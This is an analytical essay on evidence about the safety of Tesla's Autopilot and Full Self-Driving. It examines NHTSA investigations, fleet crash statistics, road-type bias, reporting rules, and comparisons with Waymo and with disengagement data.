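NHTSA can look for patterns across many crashes, which avoids some of the limits of studying a single case. In August 2021, it began investigating Autopilot after 11 crashes at emergency scenes that had warning lights, flares or cones. The investigation initially covered about 765,000 cars.

When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it reported 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact, including 19 in which it had been visible for at least ten. At 70 miles per hour, a driver who sees a stationary vehicle five seconds ahead has about 2.8 seconds to start braking hard, and one who sees it ten seconds ahead has about 7.8 seconds. Many of these failures therefore gave an attentive driver more time than the 1.7 seconds in the stop-sign example. They caused serious harm because drivers did not use the time they had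 to correct them.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily, through a software update. According to Digital Trends, the update made visual alerts more prominent, made the steering feature easier to turn on and off, and added checks on the driver. It also let the car suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

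Four months later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate, citing its own tests and crashes in cars that already had the update. These crashes show that the update did not prevent all misuse, but even an update that halved the miss rate would leave half of the previous crashes. To measure the update's effect, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile on similar roads before and after the update.

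A more prominent reminder may also just be easier for drivers to respond to. The drivers Mueller and colleagues followed soon learned to respond to Autopilot's earlier reminders.

Courts have also had to decide how much responsibility the manufacturer bears. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash involving Autopilot and awarded about $243 million, and a federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The percentage is a share of legal responsibility, not an estimate of how many such crashes better software or a more attentive driver would have prevented.

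### The investigations of FSD

NHTSA's largest current investigation of FSD concerns whether a car can detect its own limits. It began in October 2024 with four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

FSD is supposed to detect when poor visibility impairs its cameras and warn the driver. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that NHTSA found that in these crashes the system did not detect the poor visibility and alerted drivers only just before impact. In several cases, it lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Drivers therefore had no warning for most of the time they had to respond.

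Poor visibility also makes supervision harder, because the driver may see the hazard late too. A driver travelling at 50 miles per hour who can see only 60 metres through fog has less than 1.2 seconds to start braking hard for a stationary vehicle. A warning just before impact is almost useless, but it could prompt the driver to slow down if it sounded when the fog first thickened.

Tesla told NHTSA that a software update would have affected about a third of the nine crashes. NHTSA was not convinced that the updates had fixed the problem, and has found failures both before and after them. Tesla has also acknowledged that limits in its data may have led to underreporting of crashes, so there may have been more than nine.

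A separate investigation, PE25012, opened in October 2025 and covers 2.88 million cars. It follows more than 50 reports of traffic violations with FSD on and a series of crashes. A car can break a traffic law without hitting anything, so these reports may include failures that most crash records leave out. But the reports can't give a failure rate, because they depend on someone noticing and reporting each violation. The number of cars the two investigations cover doesn't give one either, because it counts cars that have the software, whether or not they failed.

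### What officials have confirmed

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, where police were dealing with an earlier fatal crash. It passed cones, flares and emergency lights, hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. The California Highway Patrol has released video of the car entering the closed section.

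The 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep and that FSD was on. When Digital Trends reported the crash, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active at impact, and the Highway Patrol had not released the car's model or software version. The driver's account may be true, but he had a reason to say that the car was driving, because two people were injured.

If the car's data confirm his account, FSD failed to respond to a marked road closure, and the camera-based driver monitoring failed to make a sleeping man take over or to stop the car in time. According to Tesla's manual, this monitoring does not activate when lighting is poor, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. The crash happened near midnight, so poor lighting may have kept the monitoring from activating, but nobody has established that it did. If FSD was off, the crash is evidence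 about falling asleep at the wheel rather than about supervising automation.

The evidence on other recent crashes comes from incomplete federal records. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* described two October 2025 crashes in Mesa, Arizona, and Seminole County, Florida. In each, a Tesla stopped in a freeway lane and another vehicle hit it. The news site Electrek linked the crashes to driver assistance by matching their details with redacted federal reports. Those reports suggest that a Level 2 system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before each crash, but the match is not an official finding.

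Even if the match is right, it does not explain why the cars stopped. The software or the driver may have braked, perhaps unnecessarily in the software's case. The car may also have stopped because its driver no longer responded to warnings, as European rules require of a Level 2 car. The San Antonio crash showed that a car standing in a motorway lane at night is a serious hazard, so a monitoring system that stops the car there can expose the driver to a new danger while protecting them from another.

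In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more fatal crashes in redacted federal records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). "Engaged" again means that someone reported the system was in use, not that it caused the crash. Autopilot and FSD are also different products, with different failure rates and uses, so a combined count is weak evidence about either.

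A fatal crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 shows how much recorded data can change the interpretation of a crash. Campbell (2026) reports in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that the NTSB confirmed in July that the driver had overridden FSD. Anyone who had counted the crash as a failure that an inattentive driver missed would have had to reconsider. But an override does not by itself clear the software. Krikorian also took over moments before his crash, and a driver may override a car because it has made a mistake, because they wrongly think it has, or by accident.

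## What fleet crash rates show

Crash investigators see only the drives that ended in a crash. A fleet crash rate divides crashes by all the miles driven, so it also includes uneventful trips and those where the driver corrected a failure. Tesla reports roughly one serious collision for every five million miles driven with FSD (Supervised).

A supervised fleet's crash rate measures the driver and the system together. A system that fails often but has a very attentive driver can have the same crash rate as one that seldom fails but has an inattentive driver. A low rate therefore doesn't show that the system could drive alone, and a high rate doesn't show whether the driver or the system is at fault.

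Tesla agrees in *Article 39*, its dashboard of evidence for European regulatory approval of FSD. *Article 39* attributes the low collision rates partly to drivers who take over when necessary and to the monitoring that keeps them engaged.

The combined crash rate is still what matters to other people on the road, and it is the right measure of whether a more reliable system has made driving more dangerous. But it is hard to find a fair baseline to compare it with.

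### What Tesla counts

Tesla began publishing quarterly crash figures for Autopilot in 2018. Hareyan reports that for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla claimed one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, against a national average of one per 702,000 miles, a ninefold difference. The figures are hard to compare over time because Tesla changed its categories in 2021 without explaining how the old ones corresponded to the new.

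In November 2025, Tesla published separate figures for FSD, with clearer definitions. A *major collision* is one in which an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. A *minor collision* changes the car's speed by at least 8 kilometres per hour within 150 milliseconds without deploying any such restraint. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, whoever was to blame.

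Tesla claimed seven times fewer major collisions with FSD. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* shows that the size of the advantage depends heavily on which cars FSD is compared with. On motorways, cars using FSD went 8.9 million miles per major collision, 5.9 times as far as Tesla's estimate of the US average, 1.5 million. But Teslas that people drove by hand, with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, went about 5 million miles, so cars using FSD went 1.8 times as far as those.

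The US average is also based partly on data from Tesla's own cars. Tesla takes a federal estimate of the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one car needed towing, and divides it by national mileage. The federal figures don't separate motorways from other roads in the way Tesla does, so the company assumes that crashes nationwide split between the two in the same proportion as crashes involving its own manually driven cars.

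The national average includes crashes in which a car was towed but no airbag deployed. Tesla would not count these as major, so including them makes FSD look better by comparison. Underreporting has the opposite effect. NHTSA estimates that drivers do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, which makes driving nationally look safer than it is.

By early 2026, Tesla was reporting 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion FSD miles in the United States and Canada, or one per 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Clubic's *Tesla recense 207 accidents avec l'Autopilot ou le FSD* gives a figure of 2.9 million miles per collision, which matches the rate for FSD away from motorways in Tesla's European evidence. Both figures can be right, but a reader who compares them will think the collision rate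 has nearly doubled or halved.

### How road type can create an advantage

Suppose a driver-assistance system has no effect on safety at all. With or without it, cars have 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2.5 in cities. People use the system mostly on motorways, which make up 90% of automated miles but only 40% of manual ones. The overall crash rates per million miles are then:

automated: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.7

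manual: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.7

The system appears to make driving 2.4 times safer, although it makes no difference on either kind of road.

In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) found that much of Autopilot's apparent advantage arose because drivers used it mostly on motorways, where crashes are less frequent. He used Tesla's quarterly reports from July 2018 to March 2021. These did not separate road types, so he estimated where people used Autopilot from the cars that Fridman and colleagues had recorded around Boston. About 93% of those cars' Autopilot miles were on fast roads, which he treated as motorways, compared with 30% of their other miles. From a large American study that recorded ordinary drivers, he calculated that crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile on other roads as on motorways.

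In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot. If *r* is the motorway rate, then

0.93r + 0.07 × 2.01r = 23.9

so r is about 22.3. In the national study, only 28% of miles were on motorways. With that mix of roads, Autopilot's rate would have been

0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 2.01 × 22.3 ≈ 38.6

The same adjustment barely raises the rate for Teslas without Autopilot, from 48.8 to 49.5. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter therefore falls from 51% to 22%. Over all 11 quarters, the average advantage falls from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters the adjusted rate is slightly higher with Autopilot.

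Goodall had to assume that a few dozen cars around Boston represented all Teslas, and that city driving raised the crash rate by the same factor with Autopilot as without it, so his 10% estimate is very uncertain. It still shows that where people used the system could explain most of a 43% advantage.

Tesla's European evidence makes some of these assumptions unnecessary, because it gives collisions and miles for each type of road. The table covers North America from January to October 2025. The FSD figures come only from cars with Hardware 4, the newest Tesla computer in the data. The manual driving figures come from Teslas with active safety features.

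| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Main through roads | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Busier town streets | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access roads | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

Across all roads, drivers had 0.20 major collisions per million miles with FSD and 0.51 without it, a 2.5-fold difference. If the manual drivers had used the same mix of roads as the FSD drivers, their rate would have been 0.39, a twofold difference. Most of FSD's advantage therefore remains after accounting for road type, unlike Autopilot's in Goodall's analysis. On every type of road, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

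Tesla also compares FSD with its early cars that have no active safety features. Those cars had 1.18 major collisions per million miles, 5.9 times the FSD rate. The gap shrinks by more than half when FSD is compared with newer manually driven Teslas instead.

### What could explain the rest

The twofold difference on the same types of road is the most favourable evidence for FSD in these figures. It could be a benefit of having both the software and a driver monitor the road, or it could come from the cars, the drivers or the conditions.

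The cars in the FSD group have Hardware 4, which is recent, while the manual group appears to include every Tesla with active safety features, some of them much older. Newer cars may have better automatic braking, which works whether or not FSD is on. Comparing Hardware 4 cars with FSD on and off would remove this age difference.

Differences between drivers also affect crash rates. Goodall found that nearly half of Tesla owners in a 2018 survey were aged 55 to 74, and fewer than 1% were under 25, the group that crashes most often. Adjusting Tesla's figures to the ages of American drivers in general raised its crash rates by about 11%. That correction applies to comparisons with the national average. Comparisons within Tesla's fleet depend instead on whether people who buy and use FSD are more careful than those who don't, or live in places with safer roads. Koopman gives a hint of how large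 such effects can be. Away from motorways, Tesla's oldest cars went 776,000 miles per major collision, compared with 505,000 for the US average, although neither group had much modern safety equipment. Something other than automation, perhaps the drivers, the places or missing reports, accounted for this 54% difference.

Differences in driving conditions are the hardest explanation to rule out. Tesla states that its fleet figures do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvre, and that drivers may choose FSD for easier situations. Suppose that on a given type of road some miles are five times as dangerous as the rest, because of snow, glare or heavy traffic. If these make up 10% of FSD miles and 40% of manual miles, the crash rate in manual driving would be 1.9 times the rate with FSD, even if FSD had no effect on safety. Drivers would have to avoid FSD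 very strongly in difficult conditions for this to explain its whole advantage, but a milder preference could explain part of it. Some people probably also switch FSD on because they are tired, which may make FSD look less safe than it is.

The five-second window matters less than critics suggest. Koopman objects that NHTSA uses 30 seconds, and that drivers can need more than five to deal with an unexpected danger. If a driver takes over from a failing system and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. Tesla counted 382 major collisions with FSD in the ten months of 2025, but the window would have to have excluded about 370 more to cancel FSD's twofold advantage. A 30-second window has the opposite fault, because it attributes to FSD crashes that happen after a driver has taken over routinely to leave a motorway.

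It would be more troubling if the data left out severe crashes. Tesla's cars report collisions automatically, but Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it had received no data because the car was too badly damaged. He also points out that the company publishes no separate death rate. A system could reduce the number of crashes that set off airbags without reducing the number of the worst ones, for example if it prevents low-speed shunts but still fails to stop for a lorry across a motorway.

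Koopman concludes that nothing useful follows from Tesla's November 2025 report. That seems right for the claim of a sevenfold advantage. The later European figures are better because they separate four types of road and give the underlying counts, and because Tesla says it audited them with the Dutch authority RDW. They make it unlikely that FSD with a driver supervising is much more dangerous than driving a Tesla by hand, but they can't establish that it is twice as safe.

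The choice of country also changes the result. People driving Teslas manually on European motorways had 0.117 major collisions per million miles, almost the same rate as American drivers using FSD on American motorways. European roads are safer for every group, so this comparison isn't a fair test of FSD, and neither is a comparison with a 12-year-old American car. Tesla's engineers drove about 793,000 miles in Europe without a collision that the company attributed to FSD. A driver with the average collision rate for manually driven Teslas in Europe would have about an 80% chance of covering that distance without a major collision.

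### Did crashes rise as the software improved?

Comparing FSD's crash rates over time is a better test of whether greater reliability can lead to more crashes. Tesla released version 13 at the end of 2024 and says drivers disengaged FSD less often in 2025. If drivers had become complacent enough to outweigh the improvement in the system, major collisions per mile should have gone up.

| Road type | Major collisions per million FSD miles, 2024 | 2025 | Change |
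|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 0.101 | 0.118 | +17% |
| Main through roads | 0.241 | 0.144 | −40% |
| Busier town streets | 0.672 | 0.383 | −43% |
| Local access roads | 1.039 | 0.597 | −43% |

At the 2024 rates, the miles that people drove with FSD in 2025 would have produced about 539 major collisions. Tesla counted 382, or 29% fewer. The same calculation for manually driven Teslas with active safety features shows a drop of less than 3%, so a general improvement in road safety can't explain the difference.

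This is evidence against a backfire in towns during that year. Drivers may still have become worse at catching failures. If version 13 had cut failures fivefold, for example, a 43% fall in crashes would mean drivers had become nearly three times as likely to miss each failure. Tesla's collision figures don't include the failure rate, so they can't show whether this happened. They also include crashes that other motorists caused, and the number of those may have changed for unrelated reasons.

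The theory gives more cause for concern on motorways, where failures are probably rarer and the driving duller. The 17% rise there could be due to chance, since the 2024 data include only 29 major motorway collisions and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 21% fall to a 75% rise. The result is consistent with both an early stage of the valley that Koopman and Osyk described and no change at all.

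The people using FSD also changed. Its mileage on Hardware 4 cars grew 4.5-fold in a year, so many of the drivers in the 2025 figures were new to it. If complacency takes a year to develop, rapid growth could hide it, because much of the fleet would be new users who are still cautious. Growth could also have brought in less careful drivers, which would hide some of the software's improvement.

Tesla cites two findings about drivers as evidence that supervision works. The monitoring system had warned the driver in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of FSD's lane changes. On motorways, it also recorded a third as many signs of fatigue per mile with FSD on as in manual driving. The low warning rate does not prove that drivers were watching, because short glances away do not trigger warnings. The fatigue result is more interesting, since boredom might be expected to increase fatigue with FSD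 on. FSD may leave people fresher, or they may use it on different trips and at different times of day.

### Why a record month is not a rate

The main source of crash data outside Tesla is the US regulator NHTSA, which has required manufacturers to report certain crashes since 2021. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a company to report a Level 2 crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Driverless systems face stricter rules, which also cover crashes that require a tow and many with only property damage.

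Tesla reported 207 Level 2 crashes for May 2026, a record at the time. Clubic notes that this exceeded the 157 Tesla reported for all of 2021, although NHTSA introduced the Order only in the middle of that year. Playtech's *236 de accidente raportate într-o singură lună pentru sistemele Tesla de asistență* gives 209 for June and 236 for July. Four of the July crashes were fatal, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026).

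None of these numbers is a rate, because companies do not have to report how many miles their customers drive. Tesla's 207 crashes in May would be one per 2.4 million miles if its cars covered 500 million miles with a Level 2 system on, or one per 4.8 million if they covered a billion. Tesla's reports for the first half of the year rose about 73%, from 476 in 2025 to 826 in 2026. But by Tesla's own figures, FSD mileage on Hardware 4 cars grew 69% in only six months between the first and third quarters of 2025, so the crash rate could have fallen even as the number of crashes rose. NHTSA also revised the reporting criteria in June 2025, so the two half-year totals may not include exactly the same kinds of crash.

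The Order's crash counts are just as unreliable for comparing manufacturers. Tesla accounts for about 85% of all Level 2 reports, by Clubic's count. Its cars send crash data to the company automatically, while another manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner calls and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA warns that a company with better data may report more crashes for this reason alone. Late reports also add to the totals. Clubic reports that NHTSA later raised one month's count by 139.

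Redactions limit what the public can learn from the individual reports. A company can ask NHTSA to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Clubic reports that Tesla has had the account redacted in 99.9% of its 3,763 reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Since Tesla also withholds the version, readers of the public files can't tell FSD crashes from Autopilot crashes.

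This makes it impossible to check Tesla's safety figures against its federal reports. For the first half of 2025, the European evidence lists 186 major collisions with FSD on Hardware 4 cars in North America, while Tesla sent NHTSA 476 Level 2 reports. The other 290 or so could be crashes with Autopilot, older computers or a takeover more than five seconds before impact, and some will have met the federal criteria without an airbag deploying. Both counts may be correct, but an outsider can't tell how many crashes fall into each group. The public has no other way to find out, because Tesla withholds the details and argues that publishing them would harm it financially.

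NHTSA did not design the Order for such comparisons. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice that keeps the requirements unchanged, calls the Order an early-warning mechanism for finding defects. For that purpose, one detailed report can be enough to start an investigation. The notice also rejects requiring companies to report near misses, because of the extra work, so the federal record will still omit failures that the driver corrects without any impact.

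### Cars with and without the feature

Researchers can use crash records from insurers and police, which don't depend on the manufacturer, to compare cars of the same model with and without partial automation. This avoids one serious problem in Tesla's figures, because a driver's decision about when to switch the system on doesn't affect which group a crash is counted in.

IIHS (2024) describes two such studies of Nissan and BMW cars. In the first, its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), examined insurance claims. Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding the Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. BMWs and Minis had 13% fewer such claims with a warning and automatic braking, and 25% fewer when they also had adaptive cruise control.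 Adding partial automation to these cars brought no further statistically significant reduction.

Claims data do not record the type of road, and many claims come from low-speed bumps that a motorway system could not prevent. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore studied police-reported crashes in 17 states, looking only at the kinds that partial automation might reduce. In her first results, Nissan Rogues with collision warning, automatic braking and adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. Rogues that also had ProPILOT Assist, a Level 2 system, had 62% fewer, which is about 17% below the rate for cars with only the other features. Cars with ProPILOT Assist and lane departure prevention also had 44% fewer lane-departure crashes than unequipped cars.

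However, the benefit was just as large on slow roads, where people seldom use ProPILOT Assist and its steering works below 37 miles per hour only behind another vehicle. The benefit was also greatest in the dark. Cicchino found that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights, which other IIHS research links to about 15% fewer single-vehicle crashes at night. She attributes the advantage to the headlights or some other difference between the cars or their buyers. Among BMWs, she found no significant effect on lane departure crashes.

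David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature, like heated seats. The studies support him only in that they found no clear safety benefit. A small benefit would have been hard to detect, because neither HLDI nor Cicchino knew whether the system was on at the time of a crash. If owners use it for 10% of their miles and it prevents 20% of the crashes on those miles, total crashes fall by only about 2%, assuming crashes are equally common on all miles. A harmful effect of the same size would be equally hard to detect.

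These were also early systems in cars now several years old. Drivers of a 2018 Rogue have to intervene often, so the car is well short of the stage at which Koopman and Osyk expect supervision to degrade. The results do not carry over to FSD, but Cicchino's finding about the headlights is a warning for anyone comparing Hardware 4 cars with older Teslas.

General Motors makes a much stronger claim for Super Cruise, a newer system. Koopman reports that the company cites 700 million hands-free miles with no crashes in which the system was at fault. At FSD's motorway rate, that distance would include about 82 major collisions, regardless of fault. Super Cruise may be better, but the two figures can't be compared because General Motors counts only crashes that were the system's fault. At Level 2, a company can blame almost any failure on the driver who should have corrected it.

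### Fleets without drivers

A driverless car has no driver to correct the system's mistakes, so the crash rate measures the system much more directly than it does in a supervised car. The best evidence comes from Waymo, whose cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

The researchers began with reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies sent to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads. They judged that an ordinary person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. The share is low because robotaxi companies report even slight damage to NHTSA. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the crashes judged serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million miles, or 1.3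 per million miles.

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |

The Austin result comes from a small sample, and even the four cities together provide only 64 crashes. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction across the four cities is probably between about 59% and 75%. The researchers also had to judge which crashes people would report, and this adds uncertainty. Still, the Waymo crash count would have to triple to remove the advantage, and the rate of injury crashes, which depends less on that judgement, was 81% lower.

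The human drivers in this comparison include people who were drunk, drowsy or on the phone. Goodall (2021) points out in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* that national crash rates include such driving, which makes them a weak standard. A system could match the average and still be less safe than a sober, attentive driver. Road type also matters when comparing robotaxis with human drivers. Waymo's researchers originally compared its cars with human driving on surface streets, and Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) have since produced separate benchmarks for motorways.

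Waymo's 68% and FSD's twofold advantage are not directly comparable. IIHS counted crashes that people would report to the police and compared Waymo with all drivers in the cities where it operates. Tesla counts mostly crashes in which airbags deployed and compares FSD with other Teslas. More importantly, Waymo achieved its rate without a driver, so the rate is evidence that one company's system can drive well on its own in certain places, but it can't be used to judge how well people supervise. Waymo also had 25 police-reportable crashes with a human supervisor on board, but without the mileage for those trips, nobody can tell whether the supervisors made the cars safer.

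Tesla's robotaxis in Austin run on software closely related to FSD, but they began with safety monitors on board. Crashes from that period show how the software performed when supervised by an employee whose job was to watch it, not by an ordinary owner. Only the fully driverless rides that followed are comparable with Waymo's.

Even those show little so far. According to IIHS, Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage but other companies do not, so no one can calculate their crash rates. The fleet is also tiny. Twenty cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would cover a million miles and have one or two police-reportable crashes at Waymo's rate, or about four at the human rate. A year with two crashes would be unremarkable at either rate.

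### From too few miles to too little disclosure

Ten years ago, the obvious obstacle was a lack of miles driven. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock estimated that an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than the American average. The figure comes from the rule of three, using a national rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Goodall restates this as 100 cars driving continuously for 12.5 years.

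Tesla's customers have now driven 8.2 billion miles with FSD, about 30 times that distance. At the national rate, they would have been involved in roughly 90 deaths, enough for a useful comparison. The main limit for supervised systems is now a lack of disclosed, comparable data rather than a lack of mileage. The comparison can't be made for FSD because Tesla does not publish the number of deaths and the federal files do not separate FSD from Autopilot.

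Driverless fleets have not driven enough miles to measure the rates of the rarest crashes. At the national rate, the 50 million miles in the IIHS study would have produced only about half a death, so the study provides little evidence about fatalities. Mileage also limits how quickly anyone can judge a new software version. Tesla counted 136 major collisions with FSD in the third quarter of 2025. Two quarters with that many collisions are enough to detect a 30% change in the rate, but they would usually miss a 10% change.

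Tesla could use a randomized free trial to remove the bias caused by who uses FSD and when. More miles of the same kind would not remove it. Tesla could give the software to a random half of eligible cars for six months and compare all crashes in the two halves, whether or not FSD was on, so that neither the choice of driver nor the choice of road could bias the result. Some owners would hardly use FSD, which would dilute the effect, but a fleet of millions is large enough to reveal quite small differences.

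Tesla could test for complacency by sorting its crashes according to how long each owner had been using FSD. If owners in their twelfth month crash more often than owners in their first, on the same software and kinds of road, they are probably supervising less well. Tesla already records each car's miles, collisions and software version.

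## What disengagements and interventions show

Collision and mileage records give the crash rate, C = f × m, but not the failure rate (f) or the miss rate (m) separately. The closest public measure of the failure rate is how often drivers take over, because a driver has to steer, brake or accelerate to correct a failure, and the car or the driver can log the takeover. But drivers also take over when nothing has gone wrong, so someone has to decide which takeovers to count.

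### Why people take over

*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) lists 35 reasons, in five categories, that 103 Tesla drivers gave for disengaging Autopilot and FSD Beta, or for the car disengaging them. The reasons come from the same interviews in which drivers described being complacent with Autopilot and tense with FSD Beta.

| Category | Examples | What it says about the failure rate |
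|---|---|---|
| The driver's own state (5 reasons) | Tired, in a hurry, enjoys driving | Nothing |
| How the driver sees the automation (17) | Jerky steering, wrong route, expected failure | Mixes failures with annoyances and guesses |
| How the driver sees other people (3) | Nervous passenger, angry motorist behind | Usually nothing |
| What the car detects about the driver (3) | Not watching, speeding | Nothing, because the lapse is the driver's |
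| Limits of the automation on the road (7) | Heavy rain, roadworks, merging lanes | Includes failures and precautions |

Failures that drivers only anticipate are the hardest to classify, because a driver who brakes before the car reaches a cyclist never learns whether the car would have braked. Drivers mentioned actual or anticipated failures 138 times, but mentioned the car running red lights or stop signs only three times.

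Those counts cannot show what share of takeovers corrected a real failure. Nordhoff's program counted each time a word for a reason appeared within ten words of a word for disengaging, so it measured how often people mentioned a reason. Most takeovers probably do not correct failures, since the drivers Fridman and colleagues recorded often switched Autopilot off for routine reasons, such as leaving the motorway.

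### California's reports

For more than a decade, California required companies testing automated vehicles to report their disengagements every year. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement counted if the technology detected a failure or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately.

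The last reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog tallied the results for three companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox's cars went three times as far between disengagements as Waymo's. Zoox's cars may have failed less often or driven on easier streets, or Zoox may have told its test drivers to wait longer before stepping in. Nuro's distance between disengagements fell from 2,044 miles to 646 in a year, which could mean worse software, harder routes or more cautious drivers. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*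 (2026) that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

The reports never covered FSD (Supervised) because they excluded systems below Level 3. Tesla could have appeared in them by testing a more automated system, but 2025 was the sixth year in a row that it logged no autonomous test miles in the state, according to EVXL's *Tesla vs. Waymo* (2026).

California stopped requiring disengagement reports on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because companies had to report every deactivation, even routine ones. This requirement is broader than the Assembly's definition, so companies may well have disagreed about what to report.

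A company must now report when a test driver takes over because of a "system failure", meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving. This excludes many harmless takeovers from the count. It may also exclude some dangerous ones, because the DMV follows SAE's narrow definition, which can leave out cases where the car misses a stop sign without malfunctioning.

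Companies must also report hard braking during tests. An event counts if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. This count doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of whether a takeover was necessary, although some of the hard braking may have been justified.

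California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) required companies to begin monthly reporting on 26 August 2026. Makers of Level 3 cars sold to the public must also report takeovers every quarter. The rules still don't cover Level 2 cars, so the public has to rely on outside testers and owners for information about FSD.

### One test and 387 owners

The research firm AMCI Testing tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in a 2024 Model 3 for more than 1,000 miles on city streets, country roads, mountain roads and motorways. *Tesla Full Self-Driving 'Occasionally Dangerously Inept' In 1,000-Mile Independent Test* (Dnistran, 2024) reports that the firm's drivers intervened more than 75 times, or about once every 13 miles. The car ran a red light at night, stopped at a green light, and crossed a double yellow line towards oncoming traffic on a winding road. AMCI's director said that FSD could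 handle the same junction many times and then inexplicably fail.

AMCI tested versions 12.5.1 and 12.5.3, so its figure is out of date. AMCI counted the times its drivers stepped in, and those drivers were supervising well enough to do so. The results therefore don't prove that a nearly foolproof system makes its operator complacent, although the chief executive of AMCI's parent company said they did.

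Electrek reported that owners logging their own drives at around the same time recorded 183 miles between critical disengagements on version 12.5. That is 14 times AMCI's distance on nearly the same software. Much of the gap is probably because AMCI counted every intervention instead of only the critical ones, though it may also have chosen harder roads.

The owners use the FSD Community Tracker, a public website. The site counts a disengagement as critical if it was for safety, such as to avoid an accident or stop the car from running a red light. Disengagements for wrong lanes, awkward merges or courtesy to other drivers are non-critical. A light tap on the accelerator does not count as a disengagement.

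The driver decides which label applies. Owners record problems on the car's screen as they happen and upload them later, and the top contributors get weekly recognition, according to Fortune (2025). The tracker also ranks contributors with more than 1,000 miles on a version by the share of their drives without a disengagement. This gives contributors who want a high rank a reason not to take over, or not to log a takeover.

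The latest figures by version come from Roth's *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a personal blog post that analyzes the tracker's data up to June 2026. The data includes records from 387 contributors. The table gives the figure for the best-documented release of each major version, followed by the figure for version 14 as a whole.

| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
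| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| All of version 14 | 1,950 |

Version 14 is 2.7 or 4.9 times better than version 13.2.9, depending on which of the last two rows is used. Roth claims a five- to eightfold improvement, more than most of these numbers support.

Small samples can produce very good results by chance. Version 14.1 briefly reached 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, when only a few early users had it. If that figure came from one disengagement in 9,300 miles, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1,700 to 370,000 miles, so the later drop to below 2,000 doesn't necessarily mean the software got worse.

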